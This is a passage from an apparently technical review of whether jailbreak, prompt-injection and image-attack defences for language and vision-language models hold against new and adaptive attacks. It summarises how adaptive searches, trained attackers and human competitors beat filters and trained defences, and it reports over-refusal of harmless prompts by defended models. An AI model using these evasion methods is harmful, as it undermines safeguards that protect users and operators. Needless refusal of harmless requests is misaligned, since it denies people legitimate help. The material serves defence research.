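|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% / 39.4% / 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% / 16.7% / 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 62.6% / 3.5% / 57.6% |

On-policy training held up much better on the two Qwen models. The zero for BCT on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the model got only 3.5% on four-option questions and had largely stopped giving usable answers. On-policy training did less damage, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on a mathematics test.

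All the jailbreaks in Han and colleagues' training and ready-made tests are role-play or invented scenarios in the style of PAIR, and their trained attacker also started from PAIR examples. Han and colleagues left out other families, such as added strings and ciphers, so the experiment shows transfer to new requests and new wording within one family. MixAT trained on PAP and succeeded against PAIR and TAP, a slightly larger difference between training and test attacks.

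### From one kind of harm to another

A defence can resist many kinds of attack and still protect against only some kinds of harm. To test this directly, a developer would train a model to resist jailbreaks about fraud, say, and then measure how well it resists jailbreaks about weapons. The studies of latent and consistency training instead used broad collections of harmful requests, so a new request from the same collection may concern a harm already covered in training.

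Some indirect evidence suggests that coverage matters. The circuit-breaker paper reports that the composition of the training data affects which harmful inputs trigger the breakers. The robust image encoders also protected much better against some categories than others in the 40-prompt test at 64/255, but they had trained on no harmful text, so differences between categories can arise without differences in training coverage.

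Han and colleagues tested transfer across subjects for a different problem, in which a chatbot fails to mention a danger the user hasn't noticed. For example, a user might ask for a toddler's snack made with whole cherry tomatoes, which can cause choking. The training and test questions came from separate areas of safety. On-policy training beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about misuse because nobody in the test was trying to get harmful advice.

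Average success rates can hide a gap between categories. Suppose a test contains 90 requests about fraud and 10 about weapons, and jailbreaks against a defence succeed on 1% of the first group and 60% of the second. The overall rate is 6.9%, which looks like strong protection, but a developer mainly worried about weapons needs the 60% figure.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

As with MixAT, some of the protection from these defences may come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Estimates of how much latent training causes this vary widely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests after targeted latent training. Le and colleagues found that the same method led models to refuse 99.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but designed to look harmful. Their own personality training led models to refuse 97.3%.

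Much of this difference presumably comes from the prompts, since those in OR-Bench-Hard are meant to be difficult. Le and colleagues don't give the untrained model's refusal rate, so training may have caused only some of the refusals. But the prompts may not explain the whole difference. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues found 96.2% compliance with harmless requests after targeted training, while Le and colleagues measured 78% for the untrained model and 13% after training.

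For Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT stopped about 39 more of every 100 WildguardTest jailbreaks but refused 25 more of every 100 harmless WildJailbreak prompts. If such harmless prompts were ten times as common as jailbreaks, the model would wrongly refuse more than six extra prompts for each extra jailbreak it stopped. The harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, and don't represent ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues chose settings that balanced safety and helpfulness on other test sets, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less. The researchers left out the harmless examples that developers usually add to safety training, and expect including them to fix the unnecessary refusals. They didn't test whether the protection against jailbreaks would stay as strong with those examples included.

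## Whether transfer survives attackers who know the defence

Developers usually test whether a defence transfers by running attacks that existed before they built it. Real attackers can study the defence first and design an attack against it, which is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks often succeed where published attacks failed. A high $T$, the share of attack-caused harm that a defence removes, may therefore reflect real protection, a weak test, or some of each.

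### Why old attacks overstate protection

Let $s(a,M)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ on model $M$, and suppose baseline harm is zero. With $U$ for the undefended model and $D$ for the defended one, a fixed attack $a_0$ and an adaptive attacker give

$$T_{\text{fixed}}=1-\frac{s(a_0,D)}{s(a_0,U)},\qquad T_{\text{adaptive}}=1-\frac{\max_a s(a,D)}{\max_a s(a,U)},$$

where each maximum covers every attack that the threat model allows. Researchers know $a_0$ because it works well on undefended models, so $s(a_0,U)$ is often close to its maximum. Nothing similar holds for $s(a_0,D)$. Suppose an old attack succeeds 90% of the time without the defence and 5% with it, which gives $T=0.94$. If a new attack succeeds 80% of the time against the defence, and nothing beats 90% on the undefended model, the true value is 0.11.

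The strength of the search matters even when the attacker's goal and budget stay the same. Malik and colleagues tried to spoil LLaVA's captions with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a standard attack and a stronger one. The stronger attack used several reference captions instead of one, and it was repeated at higher numerical precision on images whose captions it had not yet spoiled. The table gives average captioning scores.

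| Encoder | No attack | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| Encoder with web-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

FARE keeps 45% of its normal score under the standard attack but only 15% under the stronger one. The web-scale encoder keeps 67% and 43%. The encoders rank in the same order under both attacks, but the standard attack makes FARE look much more robust than it is.

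Malik's team also retested a simple defence, which is to warn the chatbot in its prompt that the image may contain an adversarial change. An earlier study had found that such prompts helped against the standard attack. Against the stronger attack, the prompts helped undefended models only marginally.

Tests on text have the same problem. The models Jain and colleagues tested looked almost unbreakable until the attackers could learn from their first attempt. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

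### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make damaging inputs harder to find without removing them. Suppose a classifier reads a single number $x$ and answers "cat" if $x$ is above 0.55. An image has $x=0.62$, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.15. Without a defence, the attacker lowers $x$ to 0.47 and the label changes.

Now suppose the developer rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth before classifying it. After a tiny change, 0.62 still rounds to 0.6, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it never moves, giving a measured success rate of 0%. But the lowest allowed value, 0.47, rounds to 0.5, which is still below the threshold, so an attacker who tries it succeeds every time. The gradient attack therefore gives $T$ as 1, when its true value is 0.

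Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, recount that early defences for image classifiers often worked by hiding gradients, and that adaptive attacks later got around them easily. Adversarial training proved much more reliable, but it can also hide gradients. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier, for example, resisted only attacks that used gradients. When an attacker with less information does better than one with more, hidden gradients are a likely reason.

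The same caution applies to a language model that resists GCG but hasn't faced rewriting attacks or people, neither of which needs gradients.

### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) is the broadest adaptive test of language-model defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the defences' developers had reported rates near zero.

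| Type of defence | Defences tested |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Repeat User Prompt, RPO |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON |

The defences were tested against four kinds of attacker: a gradient search, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes and improves attempts, and people competing for $20,000 in prizes. No defence was tested against all four. The gradient search, for example, was used only on RPO.

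Only the tests of RPO and circuit breakers involved misuse. The other ten defences target prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. The study is therefore strong evidence about how people test defences, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues ran both the language-model search and a fixed attack, a template that comes with the benchmark, on AgentDojo, which consists of office and travel tasks. Without a planted instruction, a model is very unlikely to do what the attacker wants, so we can treat the baseline as zero and calculate $T$. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

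| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | $T$, fixed | $T$, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | – | – | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 75% |
| Repeat User Prompt | 21% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 39% |
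| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the template, but remove only 29% and 11% of the harm that the adaptive search causes. Model Armor does slightly better against the adaptive search than against the template, because the template was weak even against the undefended model. The figure for Protect AI slightly understates the filter's protection, since Nasr's team excluded the tasks where the filter made an attack impossible.

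The template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it can't show whether a defence protects that model. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of the same tasks.

Two of the defences work through the prompt: Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and Repeat User Prompt repeats the user's request after it. Against either one, the attacker's search still succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on three of the four models tested. Nasr and colleagues conclude that these defences add no robustness. That fits those three models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues ran only one search per task and expect results to vary a lot between runs, so the GPT-5 Mini test should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

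Adaptive attackers have beaten defences trained on attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached 100% against circuit breakers and also defeated StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed and only generating new attacks during training gave meaningful robustness. Even that has limits, since R2D2 was trained this way and a different attack still defeated it.

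Automated attackers can also make a defence look worse than it is. In the StruQ test, the attacker got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This showed almost nothing about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise reading the successful attacks as well as counting them.

Three of the four filters failed at least 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many successful injections read like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter can't block them without also blocking a lot of harmless text. Protect AI and PIGuard already cut the number of ordinary tasks completed almost in half, though PIGuard also reduced harm the most.

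MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Knowing the design helped, but most of the attacker's success came from repeated attempts and feedback.

The human competition also suggests that keeping a defence secret is a poor substitute for making it strong. Participants didn't know that a defence might be present, yet they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

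### Random changes and majority votes

A string found by GCG works only if the model receives it nearly unchanged. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used this fragility to build a defence, *SmoothLLM*. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. This is a form of smoothing, like the averaging that Xia's team applied to image embeddings.

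SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on two older models to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of PAIR's fluent rewrites on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy gets a safe reply. With $N$ copies, the probability of a safe final reply is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

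For ten copies this gives:

| Chance that one copy is safe | Chance that the vote is safe |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 83.4% |
| 40% | 36.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% |

Voting across several altered copies of a prompt makes the usual result for a single copy even more likely. It is therefore very effective against an attack that rarely works once a few typos are added, but it is worse than running one altered copy when the prompt usually still works with the typos.

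Robey and colleagues turn the formula into a guarantee by assuming that the added string is "$k$-unstable", meaning the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the string's characters change. Their average Llama 2 prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If $k=5$, about 99% of copies are safe and the vote almost never fails, but if $k=12$, only about 10% are safe and the vote almost always fails.

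SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack relies on a fragile string, one that stops working when a few of its characters change. Xia's guarantee for images is broader and covers every change up to a stated size. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for a prompt that doesn't meet its assumption, such as a fluent rewrite, which contains no fragile string.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds even for GCG. On Llama 2, the success rate after replacing $k$ random characters of the string followed the curve

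$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They propose a weaker assumption, that the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. (Their $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not a perturbation budget.) For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the curve gives $k=6$.

This is more realistic, but the curve is an average over many strings, and two very different situations could produce the same average. If every string has a 1.3% chance of surviving in each copy, a majority of ten copies will practically never be harmful. If 1.3% of strings survive almost any edit, voting doesn't stop them, and an attacker can search for one and share it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies, so their guarantee doesn't establish whether the defence works against an attacker who knows about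 it.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. Because SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, they ran GCG on a similar system that has one, then used the resulting attacks against SmoothLLM. These were no stronger than ordinary attacks. However, the similar system may have been a poor guide to SmoothLLM, so the result is weak evidence that no adaptive attack would work.

Noise can also protect images. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before an undefended LLaVA processed it, performance under the stronger attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust models. Performance on unaltered images barely fell. The benefit remained when the attacker expected noise and optimised the image against many noisy versions, but not when the attacker was fully informed. Malik's team therefore recommend noise only where attackers don't know exactly what the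 operator does to an image.

They attribute the benefit to the instability of attacked embeddings. Noise moves an attacked image's embedding much further than a clean image's, and mostly back towards its position before the attack. With ordinary CLIP, the cosine similarity between attacked and clean embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise. With their adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise and hardly changed, so there was little for noise to correct.

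This agrees with the view that image attacks work by moving the embedding. However, the attackers wanted wrong captions and answers. Noise would also probably do little against a malicious user who makes larger changes to the image or adds readable text.

### Weaknesses that robust models share

In Schlarmann's tests, images built against the original CLIP mostly failed on robust encoders. But an attacker who knows that a chatbot uses a robust encoder would build the images against another robust encoder instead.

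Awad and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for image classifiers. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then built attacks on eight smaller models and tested those attacks on 16 larger ones. Half of each group had adversarial training. The table shows the targets' accuracy at 16/255, so a lower figure means the attack transferred better.

| Attack built on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
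|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

A developer who tested a robust classifier only with images built on ordinary models would see 48% accuracy and miss the 13%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that tests with perturbations of 16/255 can exaggerate shared weaknesses. When any wrong label counts as success, a change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse many models, even if they share no particular weakness. At 4/255, images built to fool one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, so transferred images succeeded about a fifth as often.

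Robust models still shared some weaknesses. Attack images built on an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while those built on robust models with other architectures fooled it about 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each model is sensitive to. In robust models these pixels cluster on the meaningful parts of an image, so different models' sensitive areas overlap.

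The problem is much worse for purifiers, which blur, compress or regenerate an image to remove perturbations before a classifier sees it. Attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. All the purifiers fed the same ordinary classifier, so the attacker knew everything except which purifier was in use. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier doesn't by itself make transfer inevitable, since attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

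In LLaVA, attacks also transferred between robust encoders but only weakly from ordinary CLIP to robust ones. FARE and TeCoA are both public, so an operator gains little by hiding which one a chatbot uses or by switching between them at random. The attacks were meant to make LLaVA answer questions about images incorrectly, so a separate test is needed to find out whether a jailbreak image built on one robust encoder works on another.

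### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that fails against a determined expert may still stop most other people. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. Cutting $p$ from 10% to 1% raises that cost from $10c$ to $100c$, which deters someone who values the harmful reply at $50c$ but not someone who values it at $1{,}000c$. This works only if each attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If 100 people split the $100c$ cost of finding one and share it, each pays an average of $c$.

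Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their query counts are mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first successful attack was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. The medians exclude tasks where the search never succeeded, so they understate how many queries it takes to beat PIGuard.

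In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. On GPT-5 with low reasoning, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with MELON. With the Protect AI filter, the share rose from 12.8% to 32.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the increase may be due to differences in who took part and how much they had practised. These comparisons therefore can't reliably measure how much harder a defence makes attacks for a skilled person.

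Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM puts most of the computational burden on the attacker, because GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one string and SmoothLLM uses at most about 20 per prompt. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but with 20 queries per prompt the ratio is about 13,000, or about four orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out the extra queries SmoothLLM makes on harmless requests. If an operator runs ten copies of every prompt, the nine extra queries per request add up to the attacker's 256,000 after about 28,000 requests.

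A better test would give the same informed attackers both the defended and the undefended model, and report the success rate at every level of effort, counting failed attempts. Ehghaghi's team did something similar when they measured the computation needed for attacks to succeed on half of a set of requests. For human attackers, effort would also include working hours and skill. The test would need to check whether a successful attack can be reused on other requests, and whether the replies are good enough to be worth the effort. It should also compare defences that refuse the same share of harmless requests, since a filter that blocks nearly everything is hard to beat but of little use.

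The benefit of forcing attackers to make more queries also depends on how the operator responds to failed attempts. The 33 extra queries needed against PIGuard hardly matter to an attacker running a program overnight, but they could stop one whose account is closed after ten flagged messages.

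## What predicts transfer before an attack is run

Building a chatbot to attack it is slow. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a study of misleading text in photographs, reports that training one LLaVA around a new vision encoder took about 18 hours on eight data-centre GPUs. Developers choosing between encoders would like a faster way to predict which one will protect the finished system. Nern and colleagues' sensitivity score is one candidate, but they checked it only against wrong labels.

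### The alignment test

Malik and colleagues proposed a test that needs no language model. Many adversarially trained image classifiers already exist, but their embeddings have no connection to words. The test checks whether a simple conversion can turn a classifier's embedding into CLIP's, and whether the result withstands attack:

1. Run ImageNet photographs through the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and the original CLIP encoder $\phi_c$, keeping both fixed.
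2. Fit a linear map $W$ that turns the first embedding into the second as closely as possible, by minimising the average of $1-\cos(\phi_c(x),\,W\phi_r(x))$.
3. Compare $W\phi_r(x)$ with CLIP's text vectors for a set of class names, and take the closest name as the label.
4. Attack each image at 1/255 to make the correct name less similar, and count how many labels are still right.

The paper's pseudocode uses squared distance instead of the cosine in step 2, so anyone repeating the test would have to try both.

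A linear map can rotate, stretch and combine the numbers in an embedding, but it can't recover information the encoder discarded. It can also undo some of the encoder's stability. If an attack moves $\phi_r(x)$ by $\Delta$, it moves $W\phi_r(x)$ by up to $\|W\|\Delta$, where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ stretches any vector. If an encoder is stable only because it squeezes different images close together, the map has to pull them apart again, which also magnifies the attack. This is a good reason to attack the mapped embedding and not just the encoder.

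In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues ran the test on six datasets, including photographs of pets and human actions. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% accuracy under attack on every dataset. ViT-H and ViT-G, which were first trained on attacked images and captions from the web, scored between 40% and 85%. The team then built LLaVA around some of the encoders and tried to spoil its captions with their stronger attack at 8/255.

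| Encoder | Data for adversarial training | Alignment test | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | Weak | 54.3 | 7.3 | 13% |
| FARE | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | Not reported | 87.6 | 13.0 | 15% |
| ViT-H | Web captions, then ImageNet | Strong | 82.9 | 32.9 | 40% |
| ViT-G | Web captions, then ImageNet | Strong | 85.7 | 34.4 | 40% |
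| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions | Not reported | 96.1 | 41.6 | 43% |

The test correctly distinguished ViT-B from the two larger encoders. But only those three robust encoders went through both stages, one with a poor test score and two with good ones, and three is too few for a meaningful correlation. Malik and colleagues chose AdvXLCLIP-L as their preferred encoder after seeing how it performed inside LLaVA.

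They conclude from ViT-B's result that robustness learned from images alone doesn't transfer to tasks that combine images and language. But the last column shows that ViT-B keeps nearly the same share of its normal score as FARE. Under an ordinary attack at 4/255, it keeps slightly more, 67% against 63%. ViT-B's captions are poor even without an attack, so the alignment test may have detected poor captioning rather than a failure of robustness to transfer.

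Malik and colleagues attribute the success of the web-trained encoders to the captions in their training. Encoder size can't be the whole explanation, since AdvXLCLIP-L has about 300 million parameters and beats ViT-G, which has a billion. The amount of data might explain the success, because the encoders trained on captions also saw far more images than ViT-B. Testing an encoder with equally extensive adversarial training on images without captions would help separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

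The encoder's robustness also predicted whether adversarial training of the rest of the chatbot would help. With ordinary CLIP, this training cut the caption score without an attack from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions about images from 25.9% to 30.2%. When Malik's team also let the training change the encoder, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1, so an encoder's test score may no longer apply after a developer retrains the encoder.

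### From spoiled captions to harmful replies

Between the alignment test and the LLaVA results, the attacker's budget grew from 1/255 to 8/255 and the task changed from labelling to captioning and question answering. The attacker's aim, to make a correct output wrong, stayed much the same. Robustness carried over well between captioning and question answering, with the five encoders in the table and Sim-CLIP ranking in the same order under attack on both tasks.

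Malik and colleagues didn't validate the test on harmful output. They built only one encoder with a poor test score, ViT-B, into LLaVA, and they reported no jailbreak results for it, so we can't tell from their results whether a poor score predicts more harmful replies.

The jailbreak results allow a rougher check of whether caption scores under attack predict toxic replies. The web-trained encoders beat FARE and Sim-CLIP in captioning and also led to fewer toxic replies at every budget. Among the web-trained encoders, however, caption scores predicted toxic replies poorly. In the 2025 paper, LLaVA gave 137 toxic replies with ViT-G and 272 with ViT-H, although the two encoders had almost equal caption scores. The 2026 paper lists the 272 under AdvXLCLIP-L instead. If that is right, the encoder with the better caption score led to about twice as many toxic replies. The papers also disagree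 on the attack budget, which is 128/255 in the main text of the 2025 paper and 64/255 in the 2026 paper. Some of the difference in counts may be due to chance, since each count depends on a single attack image.

A proper validation would involve building LLaVA around several encoders with low, medium and high test scores, then running the same jailbreak search on each model and subtracting the baseline harm. It would also need more than one attack image per encoder.

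### A system with two encoders

Some chatbots use two vision encoders to capture more detail from images. Malik and colleagues tested whether adding a robust encoder protects such a system and whether adding an ordinary one harms it. They gave LLaVA two encoders, each with its own connection to the language model, and ran their ordinary attack on captions.

| Encoders in LLaVA | Caption score, no attack | Caption score at 4/255 |
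|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| ViT-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| ViT-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| ViT-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| ViT-G and ViT-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Adding CLIP to ViT-G improves ordinary captions but removes most of the protection, leaving the combined system only slightly harder to attack than CLIP alone. Adding FARE has a similar but milder effect. In the 2026 paper, Malik and colleagues repeated the FARE test with the stronger attack. ViT-G with FARE scored 38.1, close to the 35.1 for FARE alone and far below the 76.6 for ViT-G alone.

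The bound on an attacker's gain helps explain this. If the language model receives two embeddings side by side and an attack moves them by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the combined movement is

$$\sqrt{\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2}.$$

With typical movements at 4/255 of 30 for original CLIP and 9 for FARE, the combined movement is about 31. The stable encoder does not cancel the movement of the unstable one. The language model was trained on unaltered images, on which CLIP is more informative than FARE, so it may not have learned to rely on the stable embedding. The combined system's normal score is almost the same as CLIP's, which suggests that the language model relies heavily on CLIP.

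In these tests the attacker always wanted to spoil captions or answers. A jailbreaker could probably use the weaker encoder in the same way, since the reasoning doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. However, Malik's team didn't run jailbreaks on the two-encoder systems.

### An advantage that disappeared inside LLaVA

Westerhoff's team studied a simpler attack, in which someone puts a sticky note with a misleading word next to an object. A model might then call a clock a taxi. They took 1,162 such photographs, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. They made two copies of each, one with the writing covered up and one with the same word added digitally.

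They first tested 99 encoders on their own by checking whether each image's embedding was closer to the name of the object or to the misleading word on the note. The notes reduced accuracy by 26 points on average. Training data had a large effect. Among ten encoders with the same architecture and training method but different data, accuracy with the notes ranged from 68% to 92%. Encoder size made no noticeable difference.

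LLaVA's usual encoder was among the most easily misled. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore trained a new LLaVA with CLIPA, an encoder with a similar architecture that had done much better when tested alone. They kept the language model, the training data and the training method the same.

| Accuracy | Usual encoder alone | CLIPA alone | LLaVA with usual encoder | LLaVA with CLIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
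| Clean photographs | 99.2% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Handwritten notes | 33.9% | 74.8% | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Fall in points | 65.4 | 24.8 | 42.5 | 44.2 |

CLIPA's advantage of about 41 points disappeared in LLaVA. Both versions of LLaVA lost slightly more than 40 points to the notes, and the version with CLIPA was worse even on clean photographs. The prediction failed even though the attacker's goal and the images were the same in both tests.

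One possible reason is that the two tests use different outputs of the encoder. The test of the encoder alone uses a single summary vector, while LLaVA uses a vector for each patch of the image. CLIPA's summary vector may give more weight to the object than to the writing, while its patch vectors still contain both. The language model then has to select the one that answers the question. With the usual encoder, larger language models in the LLaVA family did this much better than smaller ones.

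Westerhoff and colleagues point out that they used one small language model and two encoders, and didn't tune the training for CLIPA. LLaVA with CLIPA also did worse on six general tests, so some of the failure may come from a poor fit between the encoder and the training settings. CLIPA's robustness to writing in images came from its ordinary training, not from adversarial training, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that Malik's team found against pixel changes. But it does mean a developer can't assume that an encoder's score will hold after the encoder is built into a larger model.

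In the same study, the digital copy of each note was a better predictor. The handwritten and digital versions either both fooled the model or both failed to on about 85% of images for encoders and 81% for chatbots. The two versions had the same misleading word, object and attacker's goal, and differed only in the appearance of the writing.

### What hundreds of classifiers show

With more models, researchers can measure correlations properly. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran about 60,700 evaluations of 706 robust image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested whether robustness on the standard test, which uses familiar images and a familiar attack, predicts robustness under 23 changes to the images and against six kinds of unforeseen attack.

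Li and colleagues found that robustness generalised poorly to these changes, but standard robustness still had a strong, positive linear relationship with robustness under many of them. An earlier benchmark had found a similar trend with 39 models and three changes to CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues considered that evidence too narrow because all 39 models had one of two closely related architectures.

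Poor generalisation and a strong correlation are compatible. Suppose robustness to some unseen attack is always 40% of standard robustness:

| Model | Standard attack | Unseen attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 24% |

The correlation is perfect, so C is the best choice among these models for the unseen attack, but it still fails 76% of the time. If the pattern continued, even a model with a perfect score on the standard test would withstand the unseen attack only 40% of the time. A developer can therefore use a correlation to choose between existing defences, but not to establish that any of them is good enough.

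These results describe classifiers from before 2025. The study counted an attack as successful only if it caused a wrong label, so it covers changes in the images and the kind of attack, but not a change from wrong labels to harmful output. A relationship that is strong under many changes may also be weak under others, so a developer worried about one particular attack would need the correlation for that attack.

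### Robustness scores that reflect ability

A more capable model may look more robust for reasons unrelated to defence, because accuracy under attack depends partly on how well the model does without an attack. Malik's LLaVA results allow a check on seven adversarially trained encoders: the five in the earlier table, Sim-CLIP, and AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of AdvXLCLIP-L. The rank correlation between caption scores with and without the stronger attack is 0.82, where 1 means the two orders match and −1 means one reverses the other. Dividing each attacked score by the normal score lowers the correlation with the normal score only to 0.75.

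Caption quality on unaltered images therefore predicts fairly well how these encoders rank under attack, and measuring it requires no attack. It is probably not the cause of their robustness, because FARE captions unaltered images better than ViT-H and ViT-G but does much worse under attack. Original CLIP is an exception, with the best score on unaltered images and the worst under attack, and including it reduces the first correlation to 0.21. Caption quality is useful only for comparing encoders that have all had adversarial training, and even then seven encoders are a small sample.

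In the sticky-note study, six of the 99 encoders, all trained on relatively little data, recognised only 73% to 76% of objects in clean photographs and did about equally well with the notes. Judged by the fall in accuracy, they are among the most robust. The most likely explanation is that they can't read. LLaVA with TeCoA may look safer against image attacks for a similar reason, if it largely ignores the image. A predictor based on the fall in accuracy would rate encoders like these highly, so developers also need to check normal performance.

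### Whether resisting one text attack predicts resisting another

Text defences can be tested against different kinds of attack that all aim for harmful replies. Across four defended versions of Zephyr in Dékány and colleagues' results, resistance to GCG and resistance to PAP's persuasive rewrites have a rank correlation of −0.8. In Hu and colleagues' tests of four defended versions of Llama 3, the correlation between resistance to GCG and resistance to diffusion-written prompts is about −0.95. In both cases, defences that did better against GCG tended to do worse against fluent prompts.

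Four models can't establish a general rule, and these two pairs of attacks are unusually different. The contrast with the image classifiers may come from how the models in each collection differ. If all the models in a collection were trained against similar attacks but some were trained better, the better ones will tend to do better on every test, which produces a positive correlation. The text defences differ in which attack they were trained against, so a version that does well on one attack may not have been trained against the other. Before relying on a correlation from published models, a developer should check that those models were trained against the same kinds of attack as the new defence.
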